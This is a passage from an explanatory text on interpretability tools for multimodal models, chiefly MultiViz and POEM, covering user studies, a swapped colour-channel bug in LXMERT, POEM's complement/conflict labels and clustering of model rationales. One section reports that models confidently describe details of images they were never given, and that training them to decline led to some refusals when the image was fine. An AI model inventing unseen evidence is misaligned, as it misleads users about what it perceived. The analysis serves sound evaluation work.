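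Heatmaps of the model's attention and of the image regions behind its answer made no statistically significant difference, with or without this practice, and neither did a chart of the model's confidence. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations. The two studies are compatible because MultiViz has charts that the earlier study lacked. Its most helpful chart, the global view, also shows people other examples, so it resembles the practice that worked in 2018 more than a heatmap does.

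Another limitation of the MultiViz test is that the charts explain the same answer that people had to guess. A heatmap for the answer "cat" may highlight the cat, and a global view for a positive clip may show three cheerful speakers. People can work out the answer from such clues without learning a rule that applies to other inputs. With the smiling film reviewer, people would have to guess whether the model had answered "negative" for this clip, but not what it would answer if the reviewer stopped smiling. They would need to know that to tell whether the smile mattered.

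### Naming features and sorting errors

In two further studies, Liang and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, so they relied on people's confidence and agreement. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

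In the first study, 15 people in three groups wrote down the concept they thought each of 12 LXMERT features represented. The researchers sorted the 180 replies by hand into 29 concepts. Agreement was 0.18 for people who saw only the local view, 0.60 for those who also saw other examples that the feature responded to, and 0.69 for those who saw the examples with highlights. Average confidence in the three groups was 1.74, 3.67 and 4.50 out of 5, in the same order. For one feature, three of the five people who saw examples without highlights thought it tracked questions about material, and the other two thought household objects. All five people who saw the examples with words such as "counter" and "wall" highlighted said material.

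In the second study, people sorted a model's mistakes by whether it had failed to perceive something in one modality, failed to connect the modalities, or perceived and connected everything but still chosen the wrong answer. Five people used MultiViz, and five saw only the question, the image, the right answer and the model's answer. For 23 mistakes on VQA 2.0, agreement was 0.60 with MultiViz and 0.14 without it. For 10 mistakes on computer-generated scenes, agreement was 0.67 with MultiViz and 0.05 without it.

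As in the chest X-ray example, people can agree on a wrong reading. Agreement also differed from accuracy in the prediction test, where all three people who saw only importance heatmaps on VQA 2.0 scored 55% but had an agreement of only 0.39 because they chose different answers. To test the name "material", researchers could write new questions about material and about household objects and see which ones activate the feature more strongly. They could also remove the feature and see whether the model gets worse at questions about material.

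### The swapped colour channels

One investigation did find a verifiable cause of a model's errors. Liang and colleagues trained a linear model to predict LXMERT's errors from its features, and picked the five features with the highest weights. Three people inspected these in MultiViz and found that two of the features consistently related to questions about colour. LXMERT was especially bad at blue. When the correct answer or LXMERT's answer was "blue", it was right only 5.5% of the time, and errors in these cases made up 8.8% of all its errors.

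The researchers first tried to repair the model with more training data. They used the two colour features to choose 500 extra examples and retrained only LXMERT's last layer. Accuracy on the blue cases rose by 30.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for 500 random examples and 2.5 points for examples chosen with two features unrelated to colour. This is a proper test of the diagnosis because it compares the colour features with both random selection and selection by unrelated features.

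They then found the reason in the source code. Software stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, in that order, but the widely used Hugging Face version of LXMERT reversed the order when it prepared images for the model's object detector. A typical orange has the values (255, 165, 0), which reverse to (0, 165, 255), a bright blue. In two of the failures, LXMERT had called something blue "orange" and something orange "blue". A programmer can check this explanation without interpreting a heatmap, by inspecting the code, restoring the order and running the same questions again.

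The charts correctly identified colour as the problem but misidentified the type of error. Liang and colleagues say that MultiViz traced the bug to the prediction stage, since the highlights showed the model finding the right object and linking it to the right word. But swapped colour channels corrupt the image before the model processes it, so by their own scheme this was a failure to perceive something in one modality. Highlights can show that the model found the umbrella, but not that it received the umbrella in the wrong colour. A table comparing the correct answers with the model's would also have shown blue and orange swapped, and would have taken far less work to make.

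### Models that write free text

MultiViz needs a fixed set of answers and a model whose gradients it can compute. A multimodal language model has no fixed set of answers, but it chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary. A tool can therefore explain the probability of one token, such as "negative", the way MultiViz explains an answer. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) does this for images by searching for a small set of regions that most strongly influence the chosen tokens.

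If a model writes "the smile looks sarcastic" before answering "negative", a heatmap for "negative" may mostly highlight the model's own word "sarcastic" rather than the image or prompt. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) therefore estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later one, and follows these contributions back through the written reasoning to the image and prompt.

The chart of prediction weights is harder to adapt to language models. The linear fit already breaks down for rare answers in a list of 3,000, and a language model's vocabulary is much larger. A language model can also word the same judgement in many ways, such as "negative", "unfavourable" or "the reviewer hated it", so there is no single token to explain. Liang and colleagues say that tasks such as image captioning would need new stages.

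Gradients are also unavailable for models that people can use only through a company's servers. *MultiSHAP* (2025) works without gradients by masking combinations of image patches and words and calculating an interaction score for each patch-word pair. It still needs a numerical score from the model for every masked input, and not every company provides these scores.

### Prediction tests since 2025

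No study seems to have repeated the MultiViz test with people and a current multimodal language model. In the nearest studies, people did slightly different tasks. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), by He, Srinivasan and colleagues, people read a model's explanation of its answer about an image, without seeing the image, and judged whether the answer was correct. Showing them a score for the explanation's quality raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. The score helps people decide when to trust an answer, but someone could judge answers well without being able to predict the model's next answer. The 16 practitioners who tried *ExCritique* (2026), by Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, looked for flaws in written explanations and did not predict answers either.

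Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, changed the model instead. Their model selects a region of a scanned document and then answers from that region alone, so a person who looks at the region can see everything in the document that the answer is based on. In a study with 17 participants, people could recover correct answers from these explanations alone. The restriction lowers accuracy. On one large dataset, the model got 61% of answers exactly right, against 80% for a comparable model without the restriction.

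The closest recent test of prediction used only text. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked what the model would answer to a changed version of the question. This avoids the weakness of explaining the same answer that people have to guess. Reading the model's written explanation raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some people abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new answer.

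Using language models in place of human participants would be cheaper, but Hong and Roth found that it makes explanations look more helpful than tests with people do. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker of their two predictor models by about 30 points on average. On the cases that people also judged, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that language models can make their predictions without using the explanation at all. A test with no explanation is therefore as necessary for them as it was for the people who used MultiViz.

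## POEM's Sankey diagram: sorting cases by agreement and conflict between image and text

*POEM* (2024), by He, Wang and colleagues, is a visual analytics system for improving prompts. To show how a model combines two modalities, it compares the model's answers from the image alone, the text alone and both together, and sorts clips by the results. It needs only these answers, not gradients, so it also works on models accessed through a company's API.

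The POEM paper tests the system with LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, and an early preview of GPT-4 with vision. Both models are now old. On the CMU-MOSEI dataset, the model had to classify each speaker's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. The second dataset, WTaG, contains headset recordings of people cooking while an instructor guides them, and the model had to sort the cook's intent into five classes, such as "Question" and "Hesitation".

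The model receives each clip as a series of still frames and a transcript. POEM calls the frames the visual modality and the transcript the language modality. It leaves out the voice, so it cannot show when a speaker's tone conflicts with their words.

### The distance between two answers

Let $f_1$ be the model's answer from the image alone, $f_2$ its answer from the text alone, and $f_M$ its answer from both. Each answer is a list $\Delta$ of probabilities, one for each class. POEM measures how far apart two answers are:

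$$d(f_a, f_b) = \lVert \Delta_a - \Delta_b \rVert$$

It then compares the distance with a threshold, $\theta$. If the image answer and the text answer are closer than $\theta$, the case is a complement. If they are further apart, it is a conflict. The distances from each of them to the joint answer split these two groups into four types, which have the following meanings if we go by their names:

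- **Complement-redundant:** image and text give similar answers, and the joint answer is similar to both.
- **Complement-distinct:** image and text give similar answers, but the joint answer differs from both.
- **Conflict-dominant:** image and text give different answers, and the joint answer is close to one of them.
- **Conflict-distinct:** image and text give different answers, and the joint answer differs from both.

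Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the smiling reviewer who says "boring":

| Input | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Image alone | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The double bars in the formula can stand for several measures of distance, and He and colleagues don't specify one in their main text. A convenient choice is half the sum of the absolute differences. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one list into the other. For image and text it gives

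$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|0.75-0.10| + |0.20-0.20| + |0.05-0.70|\bigr) = 0.65$$

The same calculation gives 0.10 from the image answer to the joint answer and 0.60 from the text answer to the joint answer.

With $\theta = 0.3$, the case is conflict-dominant, with the image dominating. With $\theta = 0.7$, all three distances fall below the threshold, and the case becomes complement-redundant, although the model classifies the words as negative and the face as positive. He et al. also don't give the value of $\theta$ in the main text. The category also depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance, image and text are 0.92 apart, so the case would remain a conflict even at $\theta = 0.7$.

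A small distance also doesn't guarantee that two answers name the same class. The lists (0.50, 0.05, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.05, 0.50) are only 0.05 apart, but the first favours "positive" and the second "negative". POEM describes complement as two modalities contributing to the answer in the same direction, but the formula tests similarity, and similar lists can favour different classes when the top two are nearly tied.

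### Cases that fit no type

Each of the three distances can fall on either side of $\theta$. Setting out the combinations shows which ones the printed definitions cover:

| Image and text answers | Joint answer close to both | Joint answer close to one | Joint answer close to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close together | Complement-redundant | No type | Complement-distinct |
| Far apart | Conflict-distinct, as printed | Conflict-dominant | No type, as printed |

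The printed condition for conflict-distinct requires the joint answer to be *close* to both single-input answers, which contradicts the name. For the smiling reviewer, setting $\theta$ to 0.62 would satisfy this condition, because the image and text answers are far enough apart to count as a conflict and both lie within 0.62 of the joint answer. The case would be labelled "distinct" even though the joint answer is almost the same as the image answer.

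"Less than" is probably a misprint for "greater than" here. POEM's subtypes come partly from *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (Liang, Ling and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes two outcomes when single-modality predictions disagree. The joint answer may match one of the predictions, or it may differ from both, as can happen when words and speech contradict each other and the combination signals sarcasm. The amount of disagreement does not show which outcome is typical. Liang and colleagues measured almost the same amount in a set of hospital records (0.13) as in a sarcasm dataset (0.12), but one source usually determined the answer in the hospital records, while much of the information in the sarcasm data came from the combination.

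Correcting the sign leaves a different case without a type. Suppose the model's joint answer is the average of its separate answers for the smile and the harsh word, (0.425, 0.20, 0.375). At $\theta = 0.4$ image and text conflict, but the joint answer is only 0.325 from each, so it is neither dominant nor distinct under the corrected rule. The printed condition is a reasonable definition of compromise, but it has the wrong name.

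The gap among complement cases is easier to miss. Imagine a reviewer whose words and face are both mildly positive:

| Input | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Image alone | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The image and text answers are 0.15 apart. The joint answer is 0.25 from the text answer and 0.40 from the image answer, so at $\theta = 0.3$ it is close only to the text answer and the case has no type. Yet this is an ordinary case in which two weak signals add up to a confident answer. If the text answer had been slightly less confident, the joint answer would have been far from both and POEM would have labelled the case complement-distinct, even though all three answers would still have been positive.

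These problems disappear if the tool compares only the chosen classes. *MMoE* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) does this by counting how many of the two single-modality answers differ from the joint one. The count is 0, 1 or 2, so every case gets a label without anyone choosing a threshold. For the smiling reviewer, only the text answer differs, so the count is 1. Unlike POEM's rule, this one doesn't separate complement-distinct from conflict-distinct, since both have a count of 2. It also ignores confidence, so it treats a model that is 51% sure like one that is 99% sure.

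Yu and colleagues use their labels to train a specialist model for each group. They sort the training data by comparing the single-modality answers with people's labels instead of with a model's joint answer, so their groups describe the data rather than a model's behaviour, which is what POEM's groups describe. They report that ALBEF, an older image-and-text model, detected sarcasm with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 89% when both modalities pointed to the right answer and about 24% when neither did. Part of that gap comes from the sorting, because the second group consists of cases that other strong models had already got wrong from the image alone and from the text alone.

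### Where the probabilities come from

He and colleagues define $\Delta$ as a list of probabilities but don't explain in the main text how they obtain it. The usual method is to read the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) demonstrates this with news headlines. The model is prompted to return only a category name. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it assigns 97.23% to "Art" and 1.39% to "Sports".

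Anyone who runs LLaVA can read its token probabilities directly, but the version of OpenAI's guide in Cheung's *Logprobs suggestions* lists them as unavailable for the GPT-4 with vision preview model that He and colleagues used. Unless OpenAI added access in time for their study, they must have asked the model to state its probabilities, repeated each run and counted the answers, or assigned probability 1 to the class it chose.

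Under the third possibility, many of the difficulties above would not matter. If distance were half the summed differences, every distance would be 0 or 1, so any threshold between them would give the same labels and the gap among complement cases could not occur. The printed condition for conflict-distinct would also never be met, because one class cannot match two different classes.

Written reasoning causes a further difficulty. POEM lets users ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. By the time the model reaches the word "positive", it may already have written that the smile outweighs the criticism, and the next token is then nearly certain. A probability read at that point depends on the particular rationale, $r$. The probability of answer $y$ for the clip $x$ as a whole averages over all the rationales that the model might have written:

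$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

A practical way to estimate the probabilities is to run the model several times and count its answers. If seven of ten runs end in "positive", two in "neutral" and one in "negative", the estimate is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With ten runs, the standard error of the first number is about 0.14, which is enough to move a borderline case across $\theta$.

### Three layers of bar codes

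POEM shows its labels in a Sankey diagram with three layers:

1. The first layer covers all the clips. It has two bar codes, rows of thin coloured stripes, one above the other. One row shows the class the model predicted, and the other shows errors.
2. The second layer divides the clips into complement and conflict and repeats the two bar codes for each group.
3. The third layer divides them into the four types. Each type has two extra bar codes, which show what the model answered from the image alone and from the text alone.

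The length of a bar code shows how many clips it contains, and clips of the same class are next to each other. The width of each band between layers also shows the number of clips.

A Sankey diagram suits these counts because each clip belongs to one group and can follow one path. It was less suited to the importance scores in the design that the M2Lens team rejected. Sankey diagrams of probabilities have a related problem, which *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) describes for a chart of sentences that a language model might generate. A sentence becomes less probable with each added word, but the probabilities of the possible next words always add up to one, so a thin band can lead into a huge block. The chart's designers dropped the rule that the flow into a block must equal the flow out of it. Counting whole cases avoids the problem. *InconLens* (2026), a tool for comparing repeated runs of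 AI agents, also sets the width of its bands by counting runs.

The counts add up only if every clip gets a label. The printed definitions don't provide one for a complement clip whose joint answer is close to only one of the single-input answers. If 20 of 150 complement clips are like this, the bands from "complement" in the second layer to the third should contain only 130 clips. If they contain all 150, the program must have assigned the other 20 by some rule beyond the printed definitions.

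The two extra bar codes are the most useful part of the diagram for checking the labels. With $\theta = 0.7$, the smiling reviewer would be grouped under "complement-redundant", but the stripes would show "positive" for the image and "negative" for the text. A user who saw many such mismatches in that group could conclude that the threshold was too high. But the stripes show only classes, so the user can't tell from them whether the model's scores for the classes were nearly tied.

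Hovering over a band highlights its clips in all three layers. Dragging across part of a bar code selects the clips in that part and gives them a grey background. It also shows the patterns in their written reasons and a list of the clips.

### Reading dominance from the diagram

In the first case study, an expert in sentiment analysis used the diagram on CMU-MOSEI. The first two layers showed that the model tended to predict "neutral" or "positive" rather than "negative". Image and text were complementary in a large share of clips, and errors were more frequent where they conflicted. In the third layer, the expert found a dense cluster of errors under conflict-dominant. The model had answered "positive" from the image alone, "negative" from the text alone and "positive" from both together, so the expert concluded that the image had dominated. The smiling reviewer would belong in this cluster.

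The conclusion is plausible, but the first observation suggests another explanation. If the model tends to predict "positive" whenever it receives frames of a person talking, its image-only and joint predictions will often match, whether or not the person smiles. A user could test this by keeping the transcript and replacing the frames with ones of the same speaker looking bored. If the prediction stayed "positive", the smile had not determined it. The case study did not include this test.

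An engineer working with the cooking videos drew a similar conclusion about text. In a group of errors where the model had predicted "Hesitation", the stripes for the text answer and the joint answer had the same colour, so the engineer inferred that language had dominated. Those two stripes would also match in complement-redundant cases, so a user has to check that the image answer had a different colour before concluding that text dominated.

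The text may affect the prediction even when the image dominates by POEM's rule. In the worked example, adding the transcript to the image lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.75 to 0.65. One more run, with only the instructions and neither input, would be enough to calculate Shapley values for the two modalities. Suppose the probability of "positive" in that run is 0.40. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be added, as SHAP does, gives the image +0.45 and the text −0.20, but the label "image dominates" doesn't show the text's negative contribution.

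### A clash between two readings

Unlike M2Lens, POEM can record a conflict even when the smile has no effect on the joint answer. For example, a model might recognise a smile but ignore faces whenever it has a transcript. In the image-only run, it can use only the face, so its image-only answer differs from its text-only answer. POEM would record a conflict and label the text dominant, which is a fair description of that model.

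Whether POEM records a conflict also depends on how accurately the model interprets each input. If a reviewer grimaces while calling a film boring, and the model mistakes the grimace for a grin, the image answer is "positive" and the text answer is "negative". POEM then records a conflict that a human viewer wouldn't see. Someone who trusted that label might instruct the model to give more weight to words than to faces, when the problem is that it recognises faces poorly. The model can also miss a real conflict. If the reviewer smiles while calling the film boring, and the model mistakes the smile for a sneer, both answers are "negative" and POEM records agreement.

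Liang and colleagues warn of this when comparing classifiers trained separately on each modality. Their mathematical result linking disagreement to how modalities interact assumes that each classifier is as good as possible. Poorly trained classifiers can disagree often without revealing anything about the data. Such disagreement is still informative in a tool for diagnosing a model, since it can point to a perception error, but the user has to watch the clip to find out which kind of conflict it is.

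### What a model does when half the input is missing

POEM's comparison assumes that the text-only run shows what the model makes of the words. Yet a multimodal language model that usually receives images may behave strangely without one. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, studied a smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters. They replaced photographs with detailed written descriptions and asked the same questions:

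| Input with the question | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 88.29% | 0.088 |
| Written description | 72.30% | 0.254 |
| New image generated from the description | 84.36% | 0.149 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Here, the model without an image was much too confident. In the third row, the image generator worked only from the description, so it could not restore details the description had omitted, but simply having an image recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy.

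Kim and colleagues also gave text-only exam questions to LLaVA and to Vicuna, the language model LLaVA is built on. Vicuna got 53.87% right and LLaVA 39.77%, so removing the image from LLaVA's input doesn't make it perform like Vicuna.

Overconfidence can create conflicts in POEM. Suppose the image answer for a clip is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and a well-calibrated text answer would be (0.30, 0.30, 0.40). The distance between them is 0.20, so the case is a complement at $\theta = 0.3$. If the missing image makes the model overconfident and the text answer becomes (0.10, 0.15, 0.75), the distance rises to 0.55 and the case becomes a conflict.

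A different problem with newer models is that they can describe images they were never given. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories and gave the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions like those evaluators commonly use, most did so 90–100% of the time. If a prompt tells such a model to judge a speaker's words and expression but includes only the words, its "text-only" answer may rest partly on an expression it has made up.

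The wording of the prompt also matters. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when they told it that no image was available and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention that the image was missing. A POEM user could therefore get different text-only answers, and possibly different labels, for the same clip depending on the wording. In the main text of the POEM paper, He and colleagues don't specify whether they told the model that an input was missing.

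Models also use the remaining modality to infer what is missing. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) replaced the soundtracks of videos with silence and asked models what the sound was. Qwen2.5-Omni still chose the right category 46.6% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite 59.2%, by inferring the sound from the picture. When the frames were black instead, three of the four models tested inferred the picture from the sound, and the fourth, PandaGPT, stopped producing coherent answers. Replacing an input with a blank one is therefore no safer for POEM than removing it.

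Models can be trained to decline to answer when evidence is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a method that reduced ungrounded answers to blank or wrong images from 45–88% of cases to 3–18% across ten base models. It eliminated them for blank images, but also caused some refusals when the image was fine. POEM would need to handle such a model differently. "I can't tell without the image" is a sensible reply to a text-only run, but the distance rule only covers positive, neutral and negative. A tool could add "cannot tell" as a fourth class, or ask for the sentiment of the transcript alone.

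These findings cast more doubt on some of the three distances than on others. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image to test whether it uses the image, and POEM's distance from text to both makes the same comparison for a single clip. A large distance shows that adding the frames changed the answer. A small one is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the frames, or the frames may have supported what the words already suggested.

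### Learning the diagram, and its limits

Five experts commented on POEM, two from the case studies and three from separate interviews. All called the design intuitive and easy to learn. Two, including the engineer who had worked with the cooking videos, added that the Sankey diagram took some time to understand and use well, though they thought the complexity of the task justified it. The experts also wanted step-by-step guidance while they explored. The evaluation did not test whether people read the diagram correctly, for example by asking them to find the group where text overrides a smile. Such a test would be useful because the four types are easy to confuse and names like "complement-distinct" are hard to understand without an explanation.

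The diagram is already dense with two modalities. Going by the description of its layers, it contains 22 bar codes: two in the first layer, four in the second and sixteen in the third. He and colleagues acknowledge that it may become cluttered with many classes or more complex modalities, and they propose a hierarchical design that reveals detail as the user interacts with it. For emotions, such a design might first show only "pleasant" and "unpleasant", then split "pleasant" into joy, relief and amusement when the user selects it.

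The number of clips is also a limit. In a panel 500 pixels wide, a bar code of 2,000 clips gives each clip a quarter of a pixel, so single errors blur together. He et al. expect that processing thousands of clips would be too slow for immediate feedback, and they suggest parallel computing or working with a sample. POEM's users also revise their prompts repeatedly. A new prompt can change the image-only, text-only and joint answers, so updating the diagram requires repeating all three runs.

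## POEM's drill-down: from groups of errors to written reasons and new prompts

POEM's Sankey diagram can show that a model's answers followed the image in a group of clips. To find which detail of the image mattered, the system uses the model's rationales. When a user selects a group of clips, POEM finds evidence that recurs in their rationales and lists combinations of this evidence with the error rate for each. The user can then watch the clips, revise the prompt and see whether accuracy rises.

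The models differ between versions of the POEM paper. In the version with the case studies below, He and colleagues used image models such as BLIP-2 and LLaVA to describe the video frames in words. GPT-3.5, an older text-only model, then reasoned from those descriptions and the transcript, so it did not have the speaker's tone. If a rationale mentions a "cheerful tone", the model must have inferred it from the words or from the description of the face.

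### From sentences to concepts

POEM first splits each rationale into pieces of evidence and keeps the inference that the model drew from each one. For the smiling film reviewer, a model might write, "The reviewer calls the plot boring, which suggests a negative opinion, but the slight smile suggests enjoyment." POEM would extract two pieces:

| Modality | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Language | "boring" | Negative |
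| Visual | "slight smile" | Positive |

Another rationale might mention "dull" and "smiling", so counting exact words would miss the repetition. POEM therefore turns each piece of evidence into an embedding, a vector that lies close to those of texts with similar meanings. The HDBSCAN clustering algorithm then groups nearby vectors. The phrase closest to the centre of each group becomes its label, called a concept in POEM.

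HDBSCAN looks for crowded regions, so nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance. As *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) explains, it adjusts the distance between two phrases so that isolated ones count as further apart:

$$D_{ab} = \max(d_{ab},\ r_a,\ r_b)$$

Here $d_{ab}$ is the ordinary distance between phrases $a$ and $b$, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the distances from each phrase to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Suppose "one-star graphic" and "low rating on screen" are only 0.3 apart, but the fifth-nearest neighbour of each is 0.7 away. With $k = 5$, the distance between them becomes 0.7. "Boring" and "dull" have many close neighbours, so they stay close. The algorithm joins phrases that are close by this measure, ignores groups below a minimum size, and marks the leftover phrases as noise.

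### Counting combinations with Apriori

POEM then looks for concepts that occur together, using Apriori, an algorithm best known for finding goods that shoppers buy together. Suppose a user has selected five clips, and clustering has reduced their rationales to these concepts:

| Rationale | Language | Visual | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | didn't like | smile | Wrong |
| 2 | didn't like | smile, nod | Wrong |
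| 3 | didn't like | frown | Right |
| 4 | praise | smile, nod | Right |
| 5 | didn't like | smile | Right |

The number of rationales that contain a combination is its support. With a minimum support of 2, Apriori works as follows:

1. It counts single concepts. "Didn't like" and "smile" each have a support of 4 and "nod" has 2. "Frown" and "praise" have 1 each, so they drop out.
2. It counts pairs of the remaining concepts. "Didn't like" with "smile" has a support of 3, and "smile" with "nod" has 2. "Didn't like" with "nod" has only 1 and drops out.
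3. It considers the combination of all three. This can't be more common than "didn't like" with "nod", which has already failed, so Apriori rejects it without counting.

The third step saves a lot of work on real data, since 100 concepts can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

In this example, the model was wrong on two of the three clips containing both "didn't like" and "smile", an error rate of 67%. The error rate for each concept separately is 50%. The difference isn't meaningful with so few clips, but with a few hundred it would be a reason to look closer.

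High support doesn't show that two concepts are connected. "Didn't like" and "smile" appear together in three of the five rationales, but each appears in four, so we would expect about $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 5 = 3.2$ rationales to contain both even if the concepts were unrelated.

The way users select clips can also produce a pattern. Suppose a user picks a group in which the model answered "negative" from the text alone and "positive" from the image alone. Many of the rationales will then mention something negative in the words and something positive in the picture, because the user selected clips with that conflict. The pattern table can show that the positive cue was usually a smile. To find out whether the smile leads to errors, the user has to compare these clips with others that have similar words and no smile.

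### The table, the word cloud and the clips

Each row of the pattern table shows one combination with its support and errors, and the user can sort or filter by either. Beside each concept, a small stacked bar shows the classes the model associated with it. If the bar for "smile" is almost entirely "positive", the model nearly always wrote that a smile meant a positive opinion.

Expanding a row opens a word cloud of the phrases behind each concept, so a user can check whether the phrases belong together. More frequent phrases are larger, and colour shows the associated class. In the sentiment case study, the concept "didn't like" included "arduous", "boring" and "hate". Someone who describes a climb as arduous may have loved it, so a careful user would open some of those clips before trusting the label.

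Clicking a pattern or a phrase lists its clips in the case view. For each clip, the view shows the key frames, transcript, correct class, predicted class and rationale, with the evidence highlighted in the rationale. The user can also play the video. Of the three views, only this one contains the original evidence. The table and the word cloud draw only on text that the model wrote, so a grimace that BLIP-2 or LLaVA mistook for a smile appears in both as a smile.

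Such mistakes used to be very common. *Can Foundation Models Watch, Talk and Guide You Step by Step* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the WTaG cooking videos, also used BLIP-2 to describe the frames. One person checked the descriptions for six recordings and found that only about a quarter were accurate. Current models describe images far better, but a user still can't tell from a count of "smile" how many of those smiles actually occurred.

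The table also can't include evidence that the model used but that is missing from its rationale, such as a one-star graphic in the corner of the frame. Researchers can test for this by planting a cue in the input and checking whether it appears in the rationale, but POEM has no such test.

### What clustering can lose

Embeddings tend to place a sentence close to its negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) uses nine embedding models to compare "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. The negation scored 0.93 to 0.97 and the paraphrase 0.82 to 0.95, and the paraphrase did not score higher than the negation with any model.

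The problem was less severe across a dataset of sentence pairs. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the embeddings placed the first sentence closer to the second than to its own negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated only roughly similar, the negation was closer about half the time. Cao didn't test the embedding model that POEM uses, but a tool that groups opinions by embedding is likely to make this error.

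POEM could put "not boring" in the same group as "boring". The colours can help reveal this mistake in a word cloud, because the model would probably have linked "not boring" to a positive opinion, and the phrase would stand out among negative ones. In the table, however, it would be easy to overlook as a thin strip in an otherwise negative bar.

Rare evidence can disappear altogether, even though a rare cue that reverses the answer every time may be what the user needs to find. If only three rationales in 500 mention the star graphic, HDBSCAN will probably mark those phrases as noise. Even if it doesn't, Apriori would drop them for lack of support.

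HDBSCAN can treat a very large share of the text as noise. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), which analyses a social network for AI agents, it at first left out 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts. The researchers then assigned each of these to the nearest topic, which avoids gaps but may put unusual texts into groups where they don't belong. In *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026), the share treated as noise ranged from 4.4% to nearly 74%, depending on the embedding model and how the researchers represented each document. A POEM user would want to know this share, because a table looks the same whether it covers 95% of the evidence or 30%.

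The number of groups also depends on settings such as the minimum group size. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reran HDBSCAN on 12 topics with many combinations of settings. The median number of groups stayed at 8 or more when the minimum size was 15 or less, but fell as low as 3.5 with larger minimums. With fewer, broader groups, POEM might merge "slight smile" with "laughing", and the user could no longer see that only the slight smiles caused errors.

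### Turning errors into a new prompt

Once users have found a group of errors, POEM recommends two kinds of addition to the prompt.

The first is a principle, a general instruction such as "judge a smile together with what the speaker is saying". A second language model compares the rationale for each selected error with the correct answer, suggests what went wrong, and writes a lesson for that clip. It then condenses the lessons into more general ones. Users can edit these, delete them or write their own. The suggestions may be wrong, as He and colleagues warn, and are meant as a starting point.

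The second kind is a worked example, which consists of a clip, its correct class and a rationale. POEM searches a separate pool for clips whose embeddings are closest to those of the clips the user is testing, and makes sure the final set covers every class. The second model then writes a rationale for each example, and the user corrects it.

That model already has the correct answer when it writes the rationale, so it produces a justification rather than a record of how anyone reached the answer. This is fine for teaching a task, but it makes the next round of analysis harder to interpret, because a model that has just been given three tidy rationales is likely to write similar ones. If "smile" then appears less often as a reason for "positive", the model may have stopped relying on smiles, or it may only be describing its answers differently.

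### The smile that outweighed "didn't like"

The sentiment expert in the first case study began with two ready-made prompts. One had the model answer and then explain, and the other had it explain and then answer. The second gave higher accuracy, so the expert kept it. The order also matters for interpreting the rationales, because the model's written reasons can influence its answer only if they come first, and even then they don't always.

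In the Sankey diagram, the expert found a cluster of errors where the image had apparently dominated the text. The expert selected these clips, sorted the patterns by error rate and noticed one that combined "didn't like" with "smile". The model had treated the words as negative and the smile as positive, which the expert considered reasonable. But the speakers in these clips stated a clear dislike while smiling gently, and the model predicted "positive", so the expert concluded that the smile had outweighed the words.

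POEM then suggested principles based on these clips. The expert chose one about interpreting visual cues in the context of the speech and added a warning against giving one modality too much weight when the other clearly expresses an opinion. Overall accuracy rose slightly, and the model now got most of the selected clips right. Adding three worked examples, one for each class, raised accuracy to 82%.

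The improvement on the selected clips is some evidence for the diagnosis. The principle addressed a specific mistake, and that mistake became less common. But the model may simply have been reluctant to answer "negative", and a sentence that emphasises clearly expressed opinions could reduce that reluctance whether or not anyone is smiling. Two simple tests would help to separate these explanations:

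| Test | If the smile was the cause | If the model avoids "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old prompt and the words, but use frames with a neutral face | Most errors disappear | Most errors remain |
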